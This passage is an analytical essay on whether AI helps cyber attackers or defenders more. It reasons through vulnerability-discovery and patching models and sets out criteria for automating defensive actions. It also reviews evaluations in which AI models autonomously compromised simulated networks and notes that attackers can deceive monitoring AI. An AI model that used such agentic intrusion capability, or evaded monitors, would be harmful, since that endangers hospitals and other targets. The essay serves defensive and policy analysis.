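Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance (P) of stopping a missile, the ship has two interceptors per missile, and every missile that gets through hits (all invented figures). Then 4% of the missiles hit, so an attack with 100 missiles scores four hits and an attack with 1,000 scores 40, even though the ship also has ten times as many interceptors. The defender could reverse this trend only by filling the air around the ship with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do this, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it far from certain.

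They leave phishing for future work. A hospital's email filter seems closer to the missile case than to bug-finding, because blocking one message doesn't stop the next one. If the filter misses a fixed share of scam emails, then sending ten times as many puts ten times as many in the inbox.

### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The assumption that the two sides find flaws independently matters a great deal. If the gang and the company each find five of the ten flaws independently, the gang gets 2.5 zero-days on average. If both run the same tool and find the same five, the gang gets none. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may overlap more in what they find than people searching in their own ways. They call AI's short-term effect ambiguous because it could help attackers by adding to the search effort, but also help defenders by making the two sides' discoveries overlap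 more.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers and defenders find the same flaws too rarely for defensive searching to do much good. If people find flaws in random order, as he assumed, the chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw can't exceed the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. That share is tiny if the software has a vast number of flaws. Rescorla examined 1,391 flaws from a public database and found little evidence that products were running out of flaws to find. On the reading most favorable to defenders, half the flaws in a product came to light in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

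Searching also has a cost when it leads to publication. The announcement of a patch tells attackers about the flaw, and many machines stay unpatched for months. Let C_pub be the harm from attacks after publication, C_priv the harm from attackers who used the flaw secretly beforehand, and p_r the chance that attackers would have rediscovered it. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if:

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

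Suppose, for illustration, that public attacks exploiting a flaw would do $1 million of harm and secret attacks would do $250,000. Publishing the flaw would then reduce expected harm only if attackers had more than an 80% chance of rediscovering it themselves.

Rescorla's conclusion fits the low-effort end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker keeps 9.9 of its ten on average, so the defender's search has achieved almost nothing. Rescorla's data can't show how far effort can rise, because he had no measure of how hard people were searching. If more people joined the search each year, the stock of flaws could have been shrinking even while the rate of discovery held steady.

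The assumption of random order is also open to doubt. In a mailing-list exchange in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that the bugs he found tended to be ones that others were likely to find too. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question and needed more study. A 2017 RAND study, which Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the most sophisticated up to then, supported Rescorla but did not settle the matter. *Taking Stock*, another 2017 study of rediscovery, urged policymakers to evaluate more rigorously the downsides of keeping flaws secret.

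This debate was mostly about human searchers. Researchers could measure the overlap between AI tools directly by running several on the same code and counting the flaws that more than one of them finds.

### Software that keeps changing

Real software gains new flaws with every update. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge this and say that the balance would decisively favor defense only if defenders could find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. Their model has a single round, so it can't show whether defenders would keep up with new flaws.

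In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model a system's attack surface as a queue of flaws. Flaws join the queue when someone creates or discovers them, and leave when defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. In one example, five flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attacks become more frequent as the queue grows. If AI makes arrivals, patching and attacks all four times faster, the typical length of the queue stays the same, but exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If only arrivals and attacks speed up, exploits rise to 13.23.

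These counts look too low. In a stable queue, attackers must eventually exploit every flaw that defenders don't patch, which implies at least 2.5, 10 and 17.5 exploits in the three cases. With either set of counts, exploits rise about fourfold when both sides speed up and six- or sevenfold when only attackers do.

When both sides speed up equally, attackers exploit the same share of flaws as before, but four times as many flaws arrive. The result therefore depends on the assumption that AI multiplies arrivals. This assumption is reasonable for a portal whose maker rewrites it every month, especially if AI writes much of the new code. It is less reasonable for a ventilation controller that has run the same program for ten years, because a fixed stock of flaws can't supply four times as many discoveries forever. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suits the controller better, if someone can patch it.

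### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

In the ten-flaw model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice the company has to write a patch, and the hospital has to install it before the gang attacks. A simple extension, which Garfinkel and Dafoe do not make, is to suppose that defenders patch only a share p of their finds in time. With an equal effort of x on both sides, up to N, the attacker keeps:

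usable flaws = x(N − px) / N

For N = 10, this gives:

| Share patched in time (p) | x = 2 | x = 5 | x = 8 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

If the defender patches 30% of the flaws it finds (p = 0.3), the attacker still has seven usable flaws after the defender has found all ten. The attacker's gains peak at x = N/(2p), which comes before all the flaws have been found only if p is more than one half. When defenders patch half their finds or fewer, better AI on both sides keeps helping the attacker until every flaw has been found, and never starts to favor the defender. Patch rates differ between organizations, so the same attack and defense tools could help one hospital and harm another.

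The share p may also fall as discoveries increase. Suppose the hospital can install only three patches in the period. If the company finds five flaws, p is 0.6 and the attacker keeps 3.5. If both sides find all ten, p drops to 0.3 and the attacker keeps seven. After the third flaw, a tool that only finds bugs doesn't help this hospital. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. In its model, more attackers can target a flaw the longer it stays unpatched, so defenders need AI that speeds up both tasks. If AI helped the hospital raise p from 0.3 to 0.6 when both sides know all ten flaws, the attacker would keep four instead of seven.

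Sometimes one repair removes several flaws, which helps the defender. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies attacks on AI systems, where many different prompts can exploit the same weakness and a change to the underlying mechanism can block them all. Defenders then need to find only one of the prompts that exploit each weakness, as long as the repair works. Similarly, the portal's maker could remove every flaw in an old login component by deleting it. The hospital would also do better than the table suggests if it first patched the flaws that attackers were most likely to find.

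The result is worse if publishing flaws also helps attackers, as Rescorla worried. Suppose attackers learn of every flaw the company publishes, each side finds five of the ten, and the hospital patches 30% of the published ones in time. The gang can then use the 3.5 published flaws that remain unpatched, plus 2.5 that it found and the company missed, for a total of six. If the company had never searched, the gang would have had only the five it found itself.

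In this version of the model, finding and publishing flaws helps only if attackers' chance of finding a given flaw on their own (here 50%) is higher than the share of published flaws that stay unpatched (here 70%), so publishing does harm. If better AI let the gang find eight flaws by itself, its chance would rise to 80% and the company's search would help, cutting the gang's total from 8 to 7.5. Rescorla's case against searching gets weaker as attackers' tools improve.

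The number of break-ins depends on attackers' time as well as on how many usable flaws they have. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with poorly defended organizations, points out that more vulnerabilities are available than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If the gang has time for only two break-ins a month, reducing its usable flaws from seven to four may prevent none of them. AI that saves the gang time could increase break-ins even if it finds no new flaws.

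### Can defenders afford to search everything?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model measures effort by the number of flaws found and leaves out the cost of finding them. Withers argues that this cost could keep defenders from reaching saturation. Older automated security tools are cheap to run, so a defender could use them on everything. The most capable AI models are expensive to run, and they perform better with longer runs, even ones lasting hours. The defender's costs grow with the size of the attack surface, while an attacker can pay to search only a small part of it.

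Suppose a company's software has 100 components and a thorough AI search costs $10,000 per component (invented figures). Searching everything would cost $1 million, but the company has $200,000, so it searches 20 components. A gang with $50,000 can search five. If it picks them at random, on average four will be components the company never searched. If it can guess which ones the company neglected, it can spend its whole budget on those.

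Withers himself notes that AI prices are falling quickly. The price of a given level of capability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, the company could search all 100 components a year later for $100,000, half its budget. But developers still launch their most advanced models at high prices. If a new model finds flaws that the old one missed, the gang can spend its $50,000 on a few deep searches with the new model while the company searches all its components with the old one.

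Falling prices therefore help the defender only to the extent that flaws run out. Withers expects more powerful tools to keep finding new ones for the foreseeable future, because complex software written with today's methods has an effectively inexhaustible supply. But the security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, has suggested that progress will eventually make it feasible to find and patch every vulnerability in a given piece of software. In terms of the ten-flaw model, they disagree about the size of N. If N is very large, both sides could improve for years and still be in the phase that favors attackers.

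Defenders can gain something well before saturation if they and attackers find some of the same flaws. Defenders could run a cheap search of all 100 components and fix the flaws that any cheap search would find. The gang would then have to pay for a deeper search, so attacks would cost more even though many flaws remained.

Defenders can also share the cost. The company has to search the portal's code only once for all 500 hospitals that use it, so even the $1 million search comes to $2,000 per hospital. A gang that attacks many hospitals can spread its costs too. Withers adds that defenders can pool what they learn about threats, which attackers often can't do because they have to work in secret. But a shared search doesn't cover a hospital's own settings, user accounts and custom programs. Each hospital has to pay to search those itself, so the cost argument seems strongest there.

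Withers thinks the cost problem matters most against motivated, well-funded attackers. He expects AI to favor defenders slightly for now, but he gives more space to the ways it could favor attackers because the consequences would be serious, not necessarily because the evidence is stronger. His argument doesn't depend on unequal access to models, which would change the calculation again.

Software companies could use their own code to test the central disagreement, which is whether better models will eventually run out of flaws to find. They could fix every flaw that last year's best model found, then run this year's model on the same code with the same budget. If the new model found only a few more, the stock of flaws would be running low and full coverage might soon be affordable. If each new model found as many flaws as the one before, defenders would have to keep paying to run the newest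 model across their whole attack surface.

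## Which advantages of cyber attackers and defenders does AI change?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, attackers and defenders both search for flaws and differ only in how hard they search. Real attackers and defenders also do different work under different constraints. For example, a hospital's IT staff can rearrange their network, but they have to keep it running while they do. The nine defensive and nine offensive arguments that Lohn examined describe such asymmetries.

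| Advantages for defenders | Advantages for attackers |
|---|---|
| They shape the network they defend | They need only one success |
| They can limit damage in advance and recover from it | They choose whom to attack |
| They can observe their networks | They choose when to attack |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | They choose their goals |
| Attackers have to get past every layer of defense | Targets are easy to find |
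| They outnumber attackers and share information | Defenders' systems have to be reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacking risks retaliation and escalation | Defenders repeat the same mistake in many places (systematic vulnerabilities) |
| Attacking is usually illegal | Many defenders depend on one component or supplier (systemic vulnerabilities) |

AI affects some of these advantages much more than others. It is unlikely to directly change the illegality of attacking, which depends on laws and social norms. It could make systematic vulnerabilities worse if one coding assistant copies the same flawed login check into thousands of programs, although developers could also ask it to vary its designs.

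### Shaping and observing the network

Defenders decide which machines connect to each other, who can log in from outside, and what software they run. AI's help with these choices is useful only if somebody carries them out, and many organizations have not used this control even though it doesn't require AI. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the gaps that AI has exposed on "years of technical debt" (old systems and postponed repairs) and missing basic protections, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

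Attackers' newer tools make this neglect more dangerous. Agentic offensive frameworks are programs that probe a target for weaknesses using AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. They began as tools for authorized security testing, but criminals and state-backed groups later adopted them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports the NCSC's finding that these frameworks mostly rely on simple openings, such as leaked passwords and badly configured servers. A hospital can close most of these openings itself.

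Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that AI agents remove the protection that obscure organizations used to have. Skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but AI agents can also search a small hospital's forgotten web addresses and old code. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), he recommends removing every service, password and supplier connection that the organization can't justify keeping. Even a very capable AI can't exploit a service that no longer exists. Mathematical proofs that software is secure offer similar protection if their assumptions hold, such as that the hardware is reliable.

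Monitoring a network is useful only if someone can interpret the data. Large companies have analysts working around the clock, while a small hospital may have nobody reading alerts at night. Even large teams discard data because they can't examine all of it. AI that could investigate alerts reliably on its own would therefore help small organizations most. An attacker's AI is also at a disadvantage inside a victim's network, because it has to run on the victim's machines or exchange data with a server elsewhere, and defenders can detect both.

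But Lohn warns that attackers can deceive the monitoring AI by crafting patterns that make it miss real activity or see activity that isn't there, and that more capable models have historically offered more ways to do this. For now, the offensive frameworks are fairly easy to detect because they favor speed over stealth. They are likely to set off *honeytokens*, which are fake passwords or files that no legitimate user would touch. An attacker could tell the agents to work more quietly, but they would then lose some of the speed that makes them dangerous.

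### Many layers and many attempts

Attackers have to get past every layer of defense in a campaign, but they need only one campaign to succeed. AI affects both the defenders' advantage from layered defenses and the attackers' advantage from repeated attempts.

Layers of defense can protect a hospital by slowing an intruder until staff respond. Suppose a human intruder needs four hours to reach the record servers. An alert arrives after ten minutes, and a manager takes an hour to agree to disconnect the servers, so the hospital disconnects them almost three hours before the intruder would reach them. AI then cuts the intrusion to 20 minutes and the alert to ten seconds. The manager still takes an hour, so the hospital disconnects the servers about 40 minutes too late, even though AI has sped up detection far more than the attack. Roth makes the same point about real organizations, where an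 alert can arrive in seconds but a decision to take a system offline can still take an hour.

The hospital could also slow the attacker down by requiring a person to approve risky actions, such as large file transfers or mass encryption. This would delay some legitimate work, and it would help only if the attacker couldn't turn the requirement off.

Layers can also make it unlikely that any campaign gets through. If an intruder has a 20% chance of passing each of three independent layers, the chance of passing all three is 0.8%. AI that doubles the chance at each layer raises the overall chance to 6.4%, an eightfold increase. Two more layers of the same strength would lower it to about 1%, and AI might help a small IT department run them. But extra layers don't help if one flaw bypasses them all. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014, let attackers read other users' private information from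 servers that had to be open to the public.

Repeated attempts work against the hospital. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of success, then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has just under a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If AI makes 500 attempts affordable, that chance rises to 99%. The hospital would have to cut the success rate per attempt to 0.1% to bring the risk back to its original level.

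This formula assumes that failure costs the attacker nothing. In reality, a failed attack can reveal the attacker's methods and servers, which defenders can then block or shut down. Suppose each failure has a chance q of ending the campaign in this way. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If p is 1% and q is 5%, the attacker eventually succeeds 17% of the time. Making more attempts per day produces the outcome sooner but doesn't change that probability. If q is only 0.1%, because nobody investigates failed attacks or the gang can easily replace its servers, the attacker succeeds 91% of the time. How much attackers gain from being able to make many attempts therefore depends heavily on how defenders respond to the failed ones.

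### Reliability and bureaucracy

A hospital can't restart its servers every time a patch arrives, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers and grounded airlines. Attackers can usually tolerate a tool that crashes, because they can try again.

How much AI helps defenders with this problem depends on why they patch slowly. If the hospital's technicians have too many patches to install, AI that can work reliably on its own could install many of them. If they fear that a patch will stop the laboratory system, they need something closer to expert judgment about how the hospital's programs depend on each other. If the update itself is faulty, Lohn thinks that even expert-level AI may add little, since major software companies already employ teams of human experts. Defenders may also need more software they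 can patch without restarting.

Bureaucracy also delays defenders. Technicians may need permission to buy a security tool, change an email filter or wipe an infected computer. When approvals are the main delay, faster technology helps attackers more than defenders. Managers can shorten some of these delays by authorizing night-shift technicians in advance to wipe laptops, or by approving a product's future versions along with the current one. AI could also answer technical questions from officials who approve purchases. But some approvals exist because a mistake could harm patients or break the law, and faster AI doesn't remove those risks.

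### Can defenders delegate as freely as attackers?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He opened NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. His argument, as reported by Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, runs as follows:

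1. Attackers get a clear signal of success. An exploit works, or malicious software connects back to them, and automated tools are good at pursuing such signals.
2. Defensive work doesn't always have a clear success state, so an automated system may not know whether it has succeeded.
3. Defenders act on live systems. A patch can take down the connection that staff use to work from home, and a firewall rule can stop part of the business.
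4. Because errors are costly and success is hard to measure, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Chismon concludes that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defense struggles to keep up.

The claim about clear signals is strongest for breaking in. Withers likewise notes that developers can automatically check whether a model has found and exploited a flaw, which also makes such tasks useful for training. An intruder trying to stay hidden gets a much weaker signal, since they often can't tell whether the hospital's staff are watching.

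Some defensive tasks also have clear signals. A software company can run an exploit against its patched code to see whether the exploit still works. Chismon accepts that defenders can use offensive techniques to test applications before they go live, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. His argument therefore applies much more to a hospital changing its network than to the company that writes the hospital's software.

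It seems hard to dispute that automated defense can endanger live systems in hospitals. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, who supports more automated defense, warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a wrong defensive action in a medical or industrial system can be as disruptive as an attack.

Critics have a better case against the claim that attackers can delegate freely to AI. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that an attacker's AI agent might scan the wrong target, contact a victim or leave evidence that leads to an arrest. A defender whose agent breaks a connection might face discipline or a lawsuit, but usually not prison. By this reasoning, attackers also have to supervise their AI.

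How much this matters depends on the attacker. A spy who needs secrecy may keep tight control of an agent, while a gang in a country that won't prosecute it has less to fear. The popularity of noisy offensive frameworks suggests that many attackers accept a higher risk of detection to move faster. The threat of prosecution narrows the gap between attackers and defenders, but probably not by much when the attackers are beyond the reach of the police.

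Krell also disputes that a person needs to weigh every defensive action. He proposes that organizations approve certain low-risk, reversible actions in advance if each system has a clear owner and staff have tested how to undo the change. A person would then approve a class of actions once and remain responsible for it, instead of deciding again during every attack.

This reply weakens Chismon's conclusion, though Chismon accepts part of the reply. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat reports for analysts, but says researchers still need ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. For example, AI might analyze traffic records to establish every route by which clients connect to a system. If defenders can prove that many actions are low-risk, they can delegate much more to AI, and the asymmetry Chismon describes shrinks. Krell works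 for a security company and gives no measurements of how often pre-approved actions go wrong, so it remains unknown how many actions are safe to delegate.

### Quarantining a laptop and changing a firewall

The NCSC offers defenders five criteria for judging how risky it is to automate an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table explains each in plain terms and applies it to two responses a hospital might consider: quarantining a laptop (cutting it off from the network) and changing the rules of the hospital's main firewall, which controls what traffic can enter and leave.

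| Criterion | Quarantining a laptop | Changing the hospital firewall |
|---|---|---|
| *Reach*: how much the action affects | One device and usually one person | Many departments, outside clinics and suppliers |
| *Impact*: how much harm a mistake does | An office worker loses an hour | Radiologists can't log in and laboratory results stop arriving |
| *Criticality*: how essential the affected systems are | Usually low, but high if the laptop controls medical equipment | High |
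| *Predictability*: how sure staff are of the result | High | Low, unless they know every connection that passes through |
| *Reversibility*: how easily they can undo it | They can reconnect it in minutes | They can restore the rule in minutes, but not undo delayed treatment |

Quarantining an office laptop is a good candidate for automation, but a broad firewall change is not. Although a technician can undo the firewall change almost as quickly as the quarantine, its effect on patients may last much longer.

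The risk of letting AI quarantine laptops or change a firewall depends on the limits placed on it. An attacker who learns what triggers the quarantine could trick the AI into disconnecting 300 laptops at once. To limit the damage, the hospital could let the AI quarantine only five laptops an hour and exclude any that control equipment. A firewall change could be safer if it blocks a single outside address for ten minutes, or if it switches to a stricter configuration that staff have already tested on a quiet night.

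The five criteria all concern the risk of acting, and the hospital also has to consider the risk of waiting. Let r be the chance that an alarm is genuine, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and W the extra loss from waiting for a person when the alarm is real. Acting automatically has the lower expected cost if:

r > F / (F + W)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a mistaken quarantine costs $200 and waiting during a real attack costs $50,000. The hospital should automate the quarantine if more than 0.4% of alarms are genuine. If a mistaken firewall change costs $500,000 and waiting costs $1 million, more than a third of alarms would have to be genuine to justify automating the change. Faster attacks raise the cost of waiting, which strengthens the case for automating even fairly risky actions. But the comparison depends on how accurately the hospital estimates the cost of a mistaken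 action, which is why Chismon's call for better proof matters.

### Automating the whole attack

The time attackers need to prepare is one of the defensive advantages that AI could weaken most. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many experts expected a sweeping cyber offensive, but cyberattacks played a fairly modest role. Withers connects this to the slow human planning behind sophisticated attacks. If AI could carry out an entire attack without human involvement, a government could prepare one in time to support an invasion. Fast exchanges between automated systems could also leave leaders less time to calm a crisis.

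Automating every technical step of an attack might still leave delays, because officials have to decide which targets to hit and how much retaliation to risk, and they may disagree. Lohn expects such decisions to remain slow as long as people want to control the systems acting for them. How quickly a government can attack would then depend partly on how much it is willing to delegate, and defenders also have to decide how much to delegate.

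Attacks at machine speed are also older than modern AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites WannaCry, ransomware that spread from network to network without human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. But WannaCry spread by repeating one exploit, so patching that flaw protected a computer from it. The new danger is the combination of speed and adaptability. An AI agent that found the flaw patched could look for a leaked password instead.

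In July 2026, the NCSC forecast that attackers would soon be able to automate the complete process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*. A fully automated attack would still have to get past each layer of defense, and a hospital that has removed unnecessary services and can restore its records would be better placed to withstand it.

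Withers adds that unreliable AI gives an advantage to attackers who don't mind collateral damage. NotPetya, malicious software that Russia used against Ukrainian businesses in 2017, spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage. An attacker willing to accept such damage can deploy an AI system that a hospital or a more cautious intelligence agency would reject as too unreliable.

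Better reliability would reduce this advantage. Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake in 5% of its actions, and each mistake costs a hospital $100,000 but a gang only $100. The expected cost per action is $5,000 for the hospital and $5 for the gang. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, these costs fall to $100 and 10 cents. A mistake still costs the hospital a thousand times as much, but the hospital can now delegate any action worth more than $100 to the agent. Better reliability could therefore let defenders do much more with AI while changing little for gangs that already tolerated the errors.

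### Which advantages can policy alter?

Governments and managers have much more influence over how quickly defenders can act than over when attackers strike or what they want. A hospital board can decide in advance who may disconnect which systems, and regulators can define reasonable care for cases where an automated defense causes an outage. If technicians face punishment for a mistaken quarantine but not for waiting an hour during a real attack, they will probably wait. Withers recommends that the US government clarify reasonable care and liability for cyber harms from frontier AI, and fund AI research that helps defenders more than attackers. Research on predicting and reversing the effects of defensive actions would qualify, and it is also one of the needs behind Cyber Shield, the NCSC's planned AI-powered defense program.

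Policy can also help defenders benefit more from controlling and observing their networks. Software companies can ship products with unnecessary features switched off, so that each hospital doesn't have to find and disable them. Shared monitoring can help hospitals that can't staff a night shift, and sharing evidence from failed attacks can raise the chance of exposing the attackers (q in the formula above). Police can make exposure worse for attackers, but only where they can arrest the people responsible or disrupt their equipment. Against attackers the police can't reach, a hospital's own preparation has more effect. Tested backups and paper charts reduce what a gang gains by attacking that hospital, although the gang can still choose its target.

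## What do the records of 2025 and 2026 show about AI in cyberattack and defense?

Evidence about AI in cyber conflict comes from capability tests, counts of the flaws that defenders find and fix, and records of real attacks. Capability tests measure what a model can do to a practice target under conditions the testers choose. They can prove that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has tried it on a real target. Counts of findings and patches measure how much repair work defenders complete, but not how many break-ins they prevent. Incident reports and lists of exploited flaws cover only attacks that somebody noticed and made public, so a lack of reports doesn't prove that attackers were inactive.

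### Tests on practice networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the 32-step simulated attack mentioned earlier, called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the target as a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, with flaws arranged in a chain. The model starts with access to the network and has to gain full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

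Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the chain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score 3 and 6, since a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily score either. But because no earlier model had finished the chain, these successes do show that the attack had become feasible.

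This network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, q (the chance that a failure ends the campaign) was therefore zero. Under these conditions, a model that succeeds three times in ten would have an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

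AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and left no deliberate route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's December 2026 results. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, probably for a single run.

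Zero Energy had software that automatically protected individual machines, but no person or AI system responded to incidents. The attack lasted 15 hours, so the hospital manager who needs an hour to approve disconnecting the servers would have had plenty of time if something had alerted the staff.

Other conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network. However, AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

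Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization and isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

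Models seem to have improved much less at stealth than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found a sharp overall rise in cyber capability, but GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested earlier models, found that they could alter malicious code to get past a machine's defenses but left warning signs when they did. If these results hold up, monitoring has lost less of its value than barriers that nobody watches. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This isn't necessarily at odds with AISI's result, because the two evaluations used different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning.

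Tests of defensive skill are harder to interpret. SecurityBrief reported on a benchmark from the security vendor Simbian in which current models fell well short of being stand-alone defenders. Simbian has a commercial interest in the subject, so an independent repeat would be useful. More importantly, Charles Glaser's comparison requires attackers and defenders to both use AI against each other, and in AISI's tests only the attackers have it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI plans to add them. So far, the results show a large change in what unattended networks can withstand, but very little about networks with active defenders.

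### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI systems could find and patch software flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs (programs whose code anyone can read) and wrote patches without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws. Together the teams found 54, or 86%, and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA describes the patched share as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found.

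Because the organizers had planted the flaws, they knew that nine went undetected by all the teams. Nobody can know that about ordinary software. But planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. The teams also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, six in C programs and twelve in Java programs. They produced 11 patches for such flaws, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists all 11 under Java. For planted flaws, success rates in the two languages had been similar.

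DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, counting each successful submission by each team as a task. The cost per repaired flaw was higher, because submissions included demonstrations that a flaw exists and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. One efficient team would presumably spend less per flaw, because it would not duplicate anyone's work. Patches took 45 minutes on average, but outside a contest a patch may also have to wait for a busy volunteer to approve it and for organizations such as hospitals to install it.

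Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also searched open-source projects and reported flaws to the people who maintain them. Openwall (2026) recorded the figures from Anthropic's public dashboard on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November. The May figure for candidates comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

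| Open-source software only | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers 3,491 more reports and learned of 532 more patches. The share of reports with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one almost tripled.

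In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day window for fixing a flaw before its details are published, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. A rough check against the November figures shows that the 90-day window can't explain most of the gap between reports and patches. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 61% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

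Some of those reports didn't need a patch, though. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them. But Anthropic counts a finding as a "true positive" even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it, so the confirmed bugs are real but may not all matter.

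In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard listed 421. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, likewise found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Garrity's headline figure, that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of findings, is also flawed because it divides fixes by all 26,153 candidates at the time, most of which no maintainer had heard about yet.

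The critics and Anthropic disagree about how good the findings are, but they all say that fixing flaws lags far behind finding them. Organizations seem to do much better at fixing flaws in code they own. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using a different Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to the fact that they were fixing their own code. AISI searched its own research platform with AI models for two weeks, and found and fixed several real problems, including a cloud setting that let an intruder impersonate other users.

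These cases differ mainly in p, the share of discovered flaws that defenders patch in time. In the ten-flaw model, better AI on both sides never starts to favor the defender if p is one half or less. A 12% patch rate isn't a direct estimate of p, since attackers may not find the same flaws, some reports are mistaken, and users still have to install the patches. But volunteer projects look likely to have a p of one half or less, while a browser maker with paid engineers and automatic updates may well have a higher one. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, so an even better bug-finder would currently help them little.

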